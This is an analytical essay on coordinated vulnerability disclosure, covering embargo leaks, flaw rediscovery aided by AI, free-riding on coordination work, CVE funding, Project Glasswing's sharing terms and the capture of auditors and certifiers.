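Before linux-distros, makers of Linux systems shared unpublished flaws on a closed mailing list called vendor-sec. In February 2011 its moderator, Marcus Meissner, noticed that someone had broken into the server. The intruder had probably got in by 20 January and had likely been reading the list's email. Meissner (2011) explained in *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists* that the system was old and its administrators no longer had time to keep it secure.

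Meissner closed the back door but didn't know how the intruder had got in, so he publicly warned members to stop sending secrets to the list. The intruder read the warning, broke in again and wrecked the server. Meissner declared vendor-sec "dead and gone" that night. The secrets would have leaked even if every member had been discreet. The encrypted copies that linux-distros sends defend against this kind of eavesdropping, but encryption can't protect a message once a member has opened it on a computer that an attacker controls.

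In July 2022, the bounty platform HackerOne reported that one of its own employees had read customers' vulnerability reports and then reported the same flaws to those customers under an alias, hoping for a second reward. According to The Stack (2022), the employee had access from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers. One of them complained on 22 June, and HackerOne identified a suspect within 11 hours and cut off their access within a day. Before the incident became public, an account with the same alias had been accusing HackerOne of making "baseless claims" about it.

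The theft went unnoticed for weeks partly because it looked like a coincidence. Separate researchers commonly find the same flaw, HackerOne told The Daily Swig in *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain* (2022). The customer who complained doubted that this was a coincidence and gave detailed reasons.

### Secrets that outsiders work out

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the processors of most computers, caused by techniques that chip makers had used for decades to increase speed. Google's Jann Horn told Intel, AMD and ARM about them in June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. The news site The Register published a story a week early, on 2 January, according to Communications of the ACM (2018).

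Linux developers had been preparing their fix in public, as they do with most changes. Willison (2018) calls these patches the biggest public clue, and quotes an observer who thought one looked like a fix "being readied under pressure from a deadline". The full details came out on 3 January. An expert quoted by All About Circuits said many companies had expected to have until the 9th and were still testing their patches. Even so, the secret had lasted about seven months, although a great many people knew it.

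Linux embargoes in 2026 have failed in the same way but much faster. Dirty Frag, the pair of flaws that became public four hours after reaching linux-distros, let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately on 30 April. A developer put the fix for one of the flaws into the public Linux code, and a security researcher remarked that it resembled Copy Fail, a serious flaw announced the week before. An outsider known as _SiCk read the change, used it to write an exploit, and published the exploit on 7 May.

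_SiCk had never heard of the embargo, though some people assumed that an insider had broken it. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, the developer James (2026) welcomed this explanation as a correction to the record. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," _SiCk told iTnews for *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* (2026), adding that no AI was involved in the discovery.

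At the maintainers' request, Kim then published a full account and an exploit for both flaws. Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had released patches by the next day, while Debian, Fedora and others were still working on theirs, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Microsoft saw a limited number of intrusions that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

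It happened again a week later with a different Linux flaw, which the security company Qualys had reported. The developers published the fix on 14 May, and members of linux-distros heard about the flaw that evening, with the announcement planned for 20 May. But outsiders had already noticed the fix, and the embargo lasted less than three and a half hours. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) reports that one of them posted an analysis and _SiCk published two exploits the same day.

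Linux developers have traditionally fixed such flaws publicly without mentioning security, hoping nobody would notice one change among thousands. The blogger jefftk argues in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that this never worked perfectly and now works badly, because an AI model can cheaply examine every change as it appears.

### The arithmetic of a large circle

Suppose that each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking a given secret. All of them keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one leaks is

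P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the 50 makers that received CERT/CC's advisories would leak 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of the secrets sent to them. For a programme with 100 partners, like MAPP, the figure is 63%. For 50 recipients to leak less than 10% of secrets, each could leak no more than about one in 475.

Each recipient seems to leak less than 1% of the secrets it receives. At a 1% rate, a list with 50 members would have leaked about 55 of the 139 secrets that linux-distros handled in the first ten months of 2026. Openwall recorded four embargoes that ended several days early. Outsiders had worked out two of the flaws, Dirty Frag and the Qualys flaw, from public fixes, and a third was already public. But the record would miss any case where a member quietly passed a flaw to someone who then kept it secret.

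The formula also assumes that recipients leak independently. That assumption fails when one cause can affect many of them at once, as when a single intruder could read everything on vendor-sec. The Wire China found 19 Chinese companies in MAPP, 12 of them with agreements to supply vulnerabilities to a database run by China's Ministry of State Security. If government pressure made all 19 leak together or not at all, and the chance of that leak were still 1%, the programme's overall risk of a leak would fall from 63% to 56%. But a group under such pressure would probably leak more than 1% of the time, and would do it again with the next secret.

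Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that 49 of 50 recipients each leak 0.1% of the time and the other leaks half the time. The average is still about 1%, and the chance of a leak is 52%, but expelling the least reliable recipient reduces it to 5%. If all 50 leaked 1% of the time, expelling one would only reduce the chance from 39.5% to 38.9%. Hack4life's repeated leaks look more like the work of a single bad source than occasional leaks from 50 companies, so CERT/CC had a lot to gain by finding the source.

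It also isn't obvious what to count as a recipient. A company that receives a secret may show it to one engineer or to thirty, and in the HackerOne case one employee was enough to cause a leak.

### Finding the same flaw twice

A secret can also get out because someone else finds the same flaw independently. Recipients cannot prevent this by being discreet, and it can easily look like a leak.

The older evidence shows that different people sometimes find the same flaw, but not how often. Several other teams found Meltdown after Horn did. In 2020, Horn also proposed a patch for the Linux flaw that was still unfixed when Qualys reported it in 2026. HackerOne says duplicates are common but gives no number. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many flaws nobody else found, and people who find a flaw in order to exploit it don't usually report it.

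AI has given maintainers much more evidence that separate groups find the same flaws. In a discussion in April 2026, Clemens Lang of Red Hat described separate groups that used language models and reported the same flaw during its embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, saw the same thing among Linux kernel reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. A week later, Willy Tarreau (2026), in a discussion of the kernel's security *Documentation*, counted about one duplicate a day over the previous week. Tarreau had also asked a locally run model to look for one class of bug in Linux's networking code, and it found a recently published flaw without any hint.

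We can't work out the rate of duplicates from these counts. Tarreau didn't give the total number of reports, and seven duplicates in a week would be 7% of a hundred reports or 35% of twenty. People also tend to search where somebody has just found something. Copy Fail inspired Kim to look for similar flaws, and the company that found Copy Fail had already found more in the same part of Linux. Duplicates may be far rarer in software that isn't attracting this kind of attention.

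Experience has led some maintainers to give up on embargoes for these flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed while everyone waits. Coopersmith (2026) says in the same discussion that maintainers of widely used internet name servers also appear to be moving away from embargoes.

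Joshua Peisach objected that announcing a flaw draws attention to something very few people know about. Tarreau replied that criminals were probably using such flaws already, and that withholding the working exploits from the public was enough. Tarreau's argument is strong for the Linux kernel, where the same tools that find a bug can often suggest a fix and developers can merge it in days. Peisach's objection is stronger for products whose owners will take months to install the update. Greg Dahlman, another developer, said that dropping embargoes wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because AI has made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to patch.

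AI can also blur the line between leaking and rediscovery. Kroah-Hartman believes that modern language models' output is fed back into them for future runs, or that outside companies at least monitor it. In the slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), he tells developers never to upload non-public information. Dahlman thought the risk from training was small, because a two-week embargo ends long before a company could train a new model on the secret.

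Rediscovery can be added to the arithmetic. If outsiders find the flaw at a constant rate λ per day, the chance that it stays secret for T days is

P(secret holds) = (1 − p)ⁿ · e^(−λT)

Nobody knows λ, and it must vary enormously between flaws. With λ at 1% per day and p at 1%, both chosen only for illustration, the chance that the secret gets out early is:

| | 14-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|
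| 10 recipients | 21% | 63% |
| 50 recipients | 47% | 75% |

Cutting the number of people who know a secret from 50 to 10 more than halves the risk that it gets out during a short embargo, but does little during a long one, because outsiders will probably find the flaw anyway.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to tell fewer people, but those left out can't start work until the day of publication, when the attackers start too. Microsoft faces a dilemma with MAPP, the consultant Dakota Cary told The Wire China, because its Chinese partners protect users in China but could also pass the information to people who attack others. Telling fewer people also wouldn't have stopped the HackerOne theft because, according to the company's co-founder Alex Rice, reading the reports was central to the employee's daily job.

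Microsoft's other choice was to give some recipients less detail. A security firm can run proof-of-concept code against its own product to see whether the product detects the attack. With only a written description, the firm has to build that test itself and may get it wrong. If the description arrives with the patch, the firm's customers also lose their head start. These limits hinder attackers too, but they will hinder a group much less if it can get a capable model to write the exploit from the description.

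Traceable copies could have helped CERT/CC in 2003. The coordinator words each recipient's copy slightly differently, so if the text appears in public, the wording shows whose copy it was. This requires little more than some clerical work from the defenders. However, a careful leaker can paraphrase, and an exploit written from a leaked report may contain none of its wording. The method would also point to an honest company if somebody had broken into its email. It works best against a repeat leaker like Hack4life, because it can help identify the source only after the first leak.

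Of these measures, only shorter embargoes help against every route, because they leave less time for a recipient to talk, an intruder to read the mail or a stranger to find the flaw. Kroah-Hartman's slides give another reason to keep embargoes short. They put the mean time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative figure would mean that attacks now begin, on average, before the point from which the time is usually counted. The slides don't define that point or cite a source, so the trend is more useful than the exact numbers.

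When an embargo ends early, patches may be unfinished, as happened with both Meltdown and Dirty Frag. Preparing the fix before telling linux-distros reduces this risk, but in Linux's case, preparing it in public revealed the secret. Tarreau now leaves unneeded details out of the notes that accompany a fix, which gives both attackers and defenders less information to work with.

### Access to Mythos Preview

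In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) repeats Bloomberg's account of how they got in. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices. They reportedly knew about those practices from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

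The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. This is good evidence that they had some kind of access. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, as The Next Web reported in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The claim that the group was only exploring and carried out no cyberattacks comes from what its members told Bloomberg.

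None of these reports suggests that the group copied the model itself or saw Anthropic's list of unpatched flaws. But people who can use Mythos Preview can ask it to find flaws, and that access could be worth more to an attacker than a single stolen advisory. Anthropic can, however, shut off access to a model that runs on computers it or its vendors control, whereas CERT/CC could not retrieve a document once Hack4life had posted it.

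Anthropic had officially given the model to just over 50 organisations, about as many as received CERT/CC's advisories in 2003. The group reportedly got in through a company that worked for Anthropic and probably wouldn't have been counted among those 50.

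## Who free-rides on disclosure coordination, and who is left out?

Coordinating the disclosure of a secret flaw takes a lot of effort, and everyone who uses the software benefits, including companies that did none of the work. This free-riding leaves coordinators short of money and staff. Fees and membership rules can reduce it, but they also shut out people who need the warnings.

### Why no single firm pays

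Suppose ten firms use the same software library, and someone reports a secret flaw in it. Checking the report costs 10 and benefits each firm by 3. The total benefit is 30, so the check is well worth doing. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose 7, so no firm does it.

If all ten firms split the cost, each pays 1 and comes out ahead by 2. A firm that drops out still learns the result and comes out ahead by 3, while the share each of the others pays rises only to 1.11. More firms can then drop out for the same reason. Because the result is worth 3 to each firm, the check is still worth paying for if four firms split the cost at 2.50 each, but not if three split it at 3.33 each. Up to six of the ten can therefore free-ride, and every firm would prefer to be one of them.

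If one firm would gain 12 from the check, it would pay the whole cost and still come out ahead, and the other nine would pay nothing. Some arrangements that security depends on work roughly like this. Google, for example, pays Project Zero to find flaws in other companies' products. The risk is that everyone then depends on one party's budget or patience.

### Two models of sharing

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models what happens when companies agree to tell each other about attacks and defences. The US government was then encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) for this purpose.

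Their model has two firms. Firm i spends xᵢ on security and shares a fraction θᵢ of what it learns. Its chance of a breach, Pᵢ, falls with its own spending and with θⱼxⱼ, the part of the other firm's spending that benefits it. A breach costs it Lᵢ. Each firm chooses its spending to minimise

Pᵢ(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ) · Lᵢ + xᵢ

In the simplest version, help worth one dollar from the other firm protects as well as a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if nobody shared. It then spends just enough to bring its total protection up to 10:

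| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Both share half | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only firm 2 shares half | 5 | 10 |
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |

Both firms are equally well protected in all three cases, so sharing saves each of them 3.33. But firm 1 saves more if it withholds its information while firm 2 shares, because firm 2 must then spend the full 10 and has more information to share. Firm 2 gains nothing by sharing in that case, and if it stops too, neither firm saves anything.

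Sharing costs nothing in this model. A firm holds back because helping its partner lets the partner spend less. Gordon and colleagues conclude that voluntary sharing falls to zero. (They print one key inequality the wrong way round, but their derivation supports the conclusion.)

Forcing the firms to share makes both better off, though each still spends too little on security because it ignores the benefit to the other. Sharing can also make a firm slightly less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the firm cuts its security budget, which saves it more than it loses from the extra risk.

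The paper proposes charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed rebate. This would give everyone the right incentive, but the organisation would have to know each member's losses and how spending affects its risk. Few companies would share that information. The paper cites a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after an incident, and about 48% notified nobody. These figures are consistent with free-riding, but embarrassment could explain them equally well.

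Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. When one firm shares, customers trust the other firm's product more. The sharing firm can still benefit, because its rival responds to the stronger demand by raising prices, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. Sharing is therefore most attractive when products are close substitutes and price competition would otherwise be fierce.

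This result depends on customers noticing the cooperation and being reassured by it. If sharing lowered demand for the other firm's product, neither firm would share anything. Free-riding can also return when the shared information lowers the rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it. Even in the favourable case, the firms share less than would be best for society.

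Neither model includes the work of checking whether a report is true. Gordon and colleagues also explicitly leave out the cost of running the sharing organisation.

### An hour a day

The closed mailing list linux-distros has tried to get its members to do some of the coordination work. In June 2017 its administrator, known as Solar Designer, listed 18 jobs that members could do and asked new applicants to say what they would contribute. Solar Designer complained in the message (Openwall, 2017) that most of these jobs were "everyone's and thus no one's responsibility" and often fell back on the administrator. Two days later, according to another message in the Openwall archive, the list of jobs had grown to 22 and nobody had formally volunteered, although some members were already helping.

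Mark Hatle of Wind River, a company that sells its own version of Linux, then offered to help with some of the administration but said the company lacked the time or ability to do it alone. In *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, Solar Designer (2017) replied that all the administrative jobs together would take about an hour a day.

That is little work in return for early notice of serious flaws, but a member gets the same notice if somebody else puts in the hour. The workload has also been rising. Openwall counted three reports to the list in January 2026 and 22 in October.

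### One government contract

The CVE registry, which gives each publicly known security flaw a number, has depended on a single funder, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The non-profit MITRE runs the registry under contract to CISA, and security teams worldwide use its records for free.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that funding for the CVE vulnerability database would lapse the next day. The website would stay up, but no new flaws would be added after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract late on 15 April, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and had options running to March 2026, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*.

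CISA denies that it was short of money. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* describes the episode as "a contract administration issue" that the agency resolved in time. Even if that is true, the 453 organisations that could assign CVE numbers came within hours of a disruption they could not prevent.

CVE's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say CVE used to compete for leftover money but now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) record an assurance that there would be no funding cliff in March. But when a board member asked again to see the contract, MITRE's staff said they couldn't provide it, so outsiders can't check how much money there is or how long it will last.

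Congress may make the arrangement more permanent. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

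CISA insists CVE data must remain free. Free access helps defenders, since a flaw's number is most useful when everyone can look it up, but it also means CVE can't fund itself by charging readers. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program* calls for more international cooperation because the programme relies so heavily on the US government.

Some organisations have prepared alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system for identifying flaws, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. A second system is a useful backup, but if the two stop matching, people may no longer be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

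### Work that arrives uninvited

Open-source maintainers have the opposite problem to the ten firms in the example. They do much of the work of handling a report, while most of the benefit goes to people who use their software without paying. AI has made this worse because a finder can now generate a plausible report in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to establish that it is wrong.

In July 2026, GNOME (2026), which makes a widely used Linux desktop, announced new rules for its security tracker. The overwhelming majority of the vulnerability reports it receives now contain AI-generated content, which some GNOME projects forbid. The tracker's coordinator will no longer forward reports to those projects, but will close each one immediately and tell the maintainers that it exists. This spares the coordinator an argument over every report, but a report of a real flaw could easily go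 unread once it is closed.

The extra work is also one reason some volunteers want to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws. Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026), was "sorely tempted" to do so, partly because of the number of reports. In a later discussion, Stanley explained that his community tries to keep one group of volunteers from creating work for another or delaying its own work to wait for the other group. An embargo causes both problems because a coordinator has to bring in maintainers privately and then wait for them to finish.

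### The cost of keeping people out

The ten firms could end free-riding by showing the result only to firms that pay 1. Suppose an eleventh user is a small volunteer project that values the result at 0.5. Sharing the result with the project would cost almost nothing, but it won't pay the fee, so it stays unprotected. The loss could be much larger than 0.5, because the people who use the project's software have no say in whether it joins.

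Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative pays finders for research that might not otherwise happen, but the resulting protection goes first to the company's customers, who can afford to pay for it.

An intermediary that shares information selectively can also lose its sources. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services accused CERT/CC of sharing details of flaws that the firm had reported in confidence, including with potential competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose report that the firm cut ties with CERT/CC. Someone who finds a flaw and competes with an intermediary's other contacts may prefer to report it directly to the software maker, even if fewer people get the warning.

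A requirement to contribute work can exclude people just as a fee does. When someone applied to join linux-distros in January 2017, the administrator suggested getting more involved in the security community first. Kurt Seifried objected that newcomers had very few ways to do that. Solar Designer (2017), in *linux-distros subscription*, suggested reviewing other projects' software for security problems. Such reviews would show competence, but they are a lot of unpaid work for a small distributor whose users need the patches now.

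The Linux kernel's security team avoids choosing whom to warn by giving nobody advance notice. In a message of 1 May 2026, quoted in Hacker News' *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, Greg Kroah-Hartman explained that if the team told anyone early, "we will have to tell everyone about everything". He said this was the only policy that lawyers and government agencies had all accepted. It treats large and small distributors alike, but it leaves the finder of a flaw to warn them. Commenters disagreed about whether that was fair to a finder who had already reported the flaw and waited for a fix.

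### The temptation to patch first

Members of an embargo are also expected to hold back a finished fix until slower members are ready. Suppose ten makers agree to wait 30 days, and one of them has its fix ready on day 10. If outsiders find the flaw at a rate of 1% per day, a figure chosen only for illustration, there is an 18% chance that somebody finds it in the remaining 20 days. The maker can protect its own users from that risk by releasing its fix immediately.

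If the maker of one of ten affected products releases its fix early, attackers can study the fix and work out the flaw, as an outsider did with Dirty Frag. Users of the other nine products might then face attacks for 20 days with no patch. The early maker gets nearly all the benefit of releasing early and suffers almost none of the harm.

Its position is defensible, since its first duty is to its own users and it didn't choose its slower partners. The others can respond by telling it late next time. This protects the next embargo but puts that maker's users at greater risk, and they may not have known about the dispute. A shorter embargo reduces everyone's temptation to break it. If the deadline were day 14, the maker would wait only four days, and the chance of outside discovery in that time would be about 4%.

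### AI developers and Project Glasswing

AI developers could free-ride on each other's tests. Building a realistic simulated network for a hacking test is expensive, but once one developer has paid for it, an intermediary can use it to test a rival's model at little extra cost. The rival could also skip the test and argue that its model is no more capable than one an intermediary has already checked. That argument is weak because models with similar scores on public benchmarks can perform differently when given better tools or a larger budget.

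A rival can also benefit from defensive work that it didn't fund. For instance, Anthropic gives free credits to the partners in Project Glasswing, which helps them use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. Those fixes help reduce the risk that another developer's customers will cause serious damage if it later releases a similar model. Anthropic may still find the expense worthwhile for the publicity and later sales, like the firm that gains 12 from a check costing 10.

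Access to the model is a commercial advantage for the partners too. A bank can repair its systems before its competitors know they have the same problem, and a security firm can build what it learns into its products. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) reports that the partners were also barred from sharing their findings at first. Anthropic told Reuters that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", Babu reported, but acknowledged that partners had asked for confidentiality protections, which were included in the agreements they signed.

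Partners had sensible reasons to want confidentiality terms. A company wouldn't want its weaknesses made public before it could fix them, and might not want customers to know how many there were. But other companies often run the same software. If a partner found a flaw in a shared component and the terms kept it from warning them, confidentiality would protect the partner while leaving those companies exposed.

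Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made this objection in a May 2026 letter, writing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", as Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports. By then Anthropic had already begun to loosen the terms. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic started telling partners the week before the change became public. Partners may now disclose that they belong to Glasswing and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. Permitted recipients include other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Partners must still follow the norms of coordinated disclosure.

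The new terms allow sharing but don't require it, so the incentives in the two economic models still apply. A bank might share a finding because an attack on any other large bank would frighten its own customers. A security firm that sells protection against a flaw has more reason to keep the details to itself for as long as it can.

Companies left out of Glasswing can also turn to other developers. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French startup Mistral AI were offering their own counterparts to Mythos to large organisations without access, such as European banks. If enough of them buy one, Anthropic's restriction will do less to limit how many organisations have this kind of capability.

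## How do intermediaries come to serve one party?

An intermediary that can't make free-riders pay has to get its money and secrets from someone else, which gives it a reason to please that party. An intermediary is captured when it serves the party it checks, its funder or a government instead of the people who rely on it. These roles can overlap, since a company that pays for its own audit is both the funder and the party being checked.

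An intermediary can serve one party without taking a bribe or lying outright, by warning one group early, describing its findings vaguely or staying silent. People who can't see the secret will struggle to tell these choices from honest caution.

### Checkers that the checked party chooses

Some software makers can assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. Such a maker helps decide whether a bug counts as a security flaw, and it may prefer a quiet fix to another entry on a public list. The usual defence is that the maker knows the product best. An outsider may see a program crash without knowing whether an attacker could exploit the crash, while the maker's engineers can read the code and find out.

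That is a good argument for having the maker do the analysis, but a weaker one for letting it make the final decision. The harm is limited here because a finder who disagrees can publish the flaw anyway. Someone who doubts a developer's claim about a secret capability can't do that, because the developer holds the evidence.

Pollution audits in India provide much better evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own checkers. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant hired its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably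 skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
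- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

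The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked some of those plants too, without warning their auditors. The approximate share of readings within the legal limit was:

| | According to auditors | According to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%.

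The false reports tended to put pollution just under the limit, which kept the plant out of trouble without making it look suspiciously clean. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. The new system reduced this habit but didn't end it, as 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

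The new system improved reporting by changing how the same auditors behaved, not by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system.

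Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

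The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since more honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them. It took its harshest actions, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and change nothing. Auditors would also still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

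It is unclear how far this carries over to an intermediary that checks secrets. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest. They also caution that their results come from one setting over two years, and that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. In Gujarat, a re-check meant taking another sample from the same pipe or chimney with a standard method, whereas re-checking a secret exploit means showing it to another organisation, from which it could also leak.

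Random assignment was also easy in Gujarat because dozens of firms could do the same job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments save effort but give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

### The profit in saying little

An intermediary can also fail the people who rely on it without reporting anything false. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

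The argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't, but that buyers correctly infer what a certificate, or the lack of one, implies. It also assumes a completely honest certifier that can discover the quality, decides how much to reveal, and charges every seller the same fee.

Suppose, for example, that three kinds of product are equally common and worth 10, 20 and 30 to buyers. Sellers have no use for the products, and buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worth 10. If the certifier reveals the exact quality, a certificate raises the three sellers' prices by 0, 10 and 20. A fee of 10 attracts two sellers and a fee of 20 attracts one, so the certifier earns an average of 6.67 across all three sellers with either fee.

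Now suppose the certificate reveals only that the seller applied for it. If every seller applies, buyers pay the average value of 20 for a certified product, so every seller is willing to pay a fee of up to 10. Sellers pay only to avoid the suspicion buyers would have of an uncertified product. The certifier now earns 10 per seller, although the certificate doesn't help buyers tell the products apart. All the products in this example are worth selling, so the minimal standard excludes nobody.

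The result depends heavily on that suspicion and on the monopoly. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

How a certifier charges also affects how much it reveals. In the example, a certifier that charged 0, 10 and 20 for the three grades could reveal everything and still earn an average of 10. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) proves a general version of this. A profit-maximising certifier that can charge only a flat fee will reveal less, but regulators have favoured flat fees because a certifier that earns more from good grades is tempted to inflate them. The paper's model leaves out dishonest grading, so it can't settle which problem is worse. Gujarat could use flat fees safely because the rules fixed what an audit report had to contain.

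Later models also predict that buyers learn less than they could. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. In its model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher pass mark but tests fewer products. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) finds that the certifier's most profitable design discloses only part of the information.

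Imprecise certificates can sometimes keep a certifier honest, though. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) models a certifier that could sell a good certificate for a bribe. Buyers learn a product's quality by using it, and stop trusting the certifier once they catch a false certificate. If the best certificate adds 100 to a product's price, a producer with a bad product might pay nearly 100 for it. If less precise certificates differ in value by only 40, the bribe can't exceed 40, and the certifier's future income is more likely to outweigh it. A certifier that cares only moderately about the future may therefore stay honest only if its certificates are imprecise.

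This protection works only if people eventually find out whether the intermediary was right. Someone who buys a certified machine soon learns whether it works, but someone who reads that an AI model could break into a power grid may never learn whether that was true. An intermediary that falsely confirmed such a claim might therefore face no consequences.

A developer that wants to avoid suspicion may be satisfied with the statement "independent experts reviewed our claim". If the experts accept that wording too, readers still don't know whether the claim is true, even though nobody has lied.

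### Brokers who profit from knowing early

An intermediary's funder may want something different from what the checked party wants. In the early 2000s, the company iDefense began paying researchers for software flaws and sharing them with subscribers, who paid to protect themselves before others could. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) examines whether such a broker would serve the public better than CERT/CC, which paid finders nothing and eventually made the flaws public.

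In one model, a well-meaning researcher and a criminal hacker race to find a single flaw. A monopoly broker pays the researcher for it and charges users a subscription fee. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack. Once its subscribers are safe, the broker can leak the flaw to the public without penalty.

A broker can make its subscription more valuable by leaking the flaw. Suppose the researcher and the hacker each have a 40% chance of finding the flaw during the product's life. In the model, the researcher finds it first 32% of the time, and the hacker finds it later in a quarter of those cases, or 8% overall. If the broker keeps the flaw secret, a subscription prevents an attack only in that 8%. If the broker leaks it, hackers can attack non-subscribers in the full 32%, so a subscription is worth four times as much.

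If those chances stay the same, the broker's most profitable fee is also four times as high. Kannan and Telang's formulas also imply that only a third of users subscribe at the most profitable fee, whether or not the broker leaks. The other two thirds would rather risk the attack than pay the fee.

Within the model, Kannan and Telang prove three main results:

- A broker that is free to leak usually leaves users worse off than CERT/CC does. This can be true even if nobody reports flaws to CERT/CC, so that it has nothing to pass on. If finding flaws takes enough effort, it is always true in that case.
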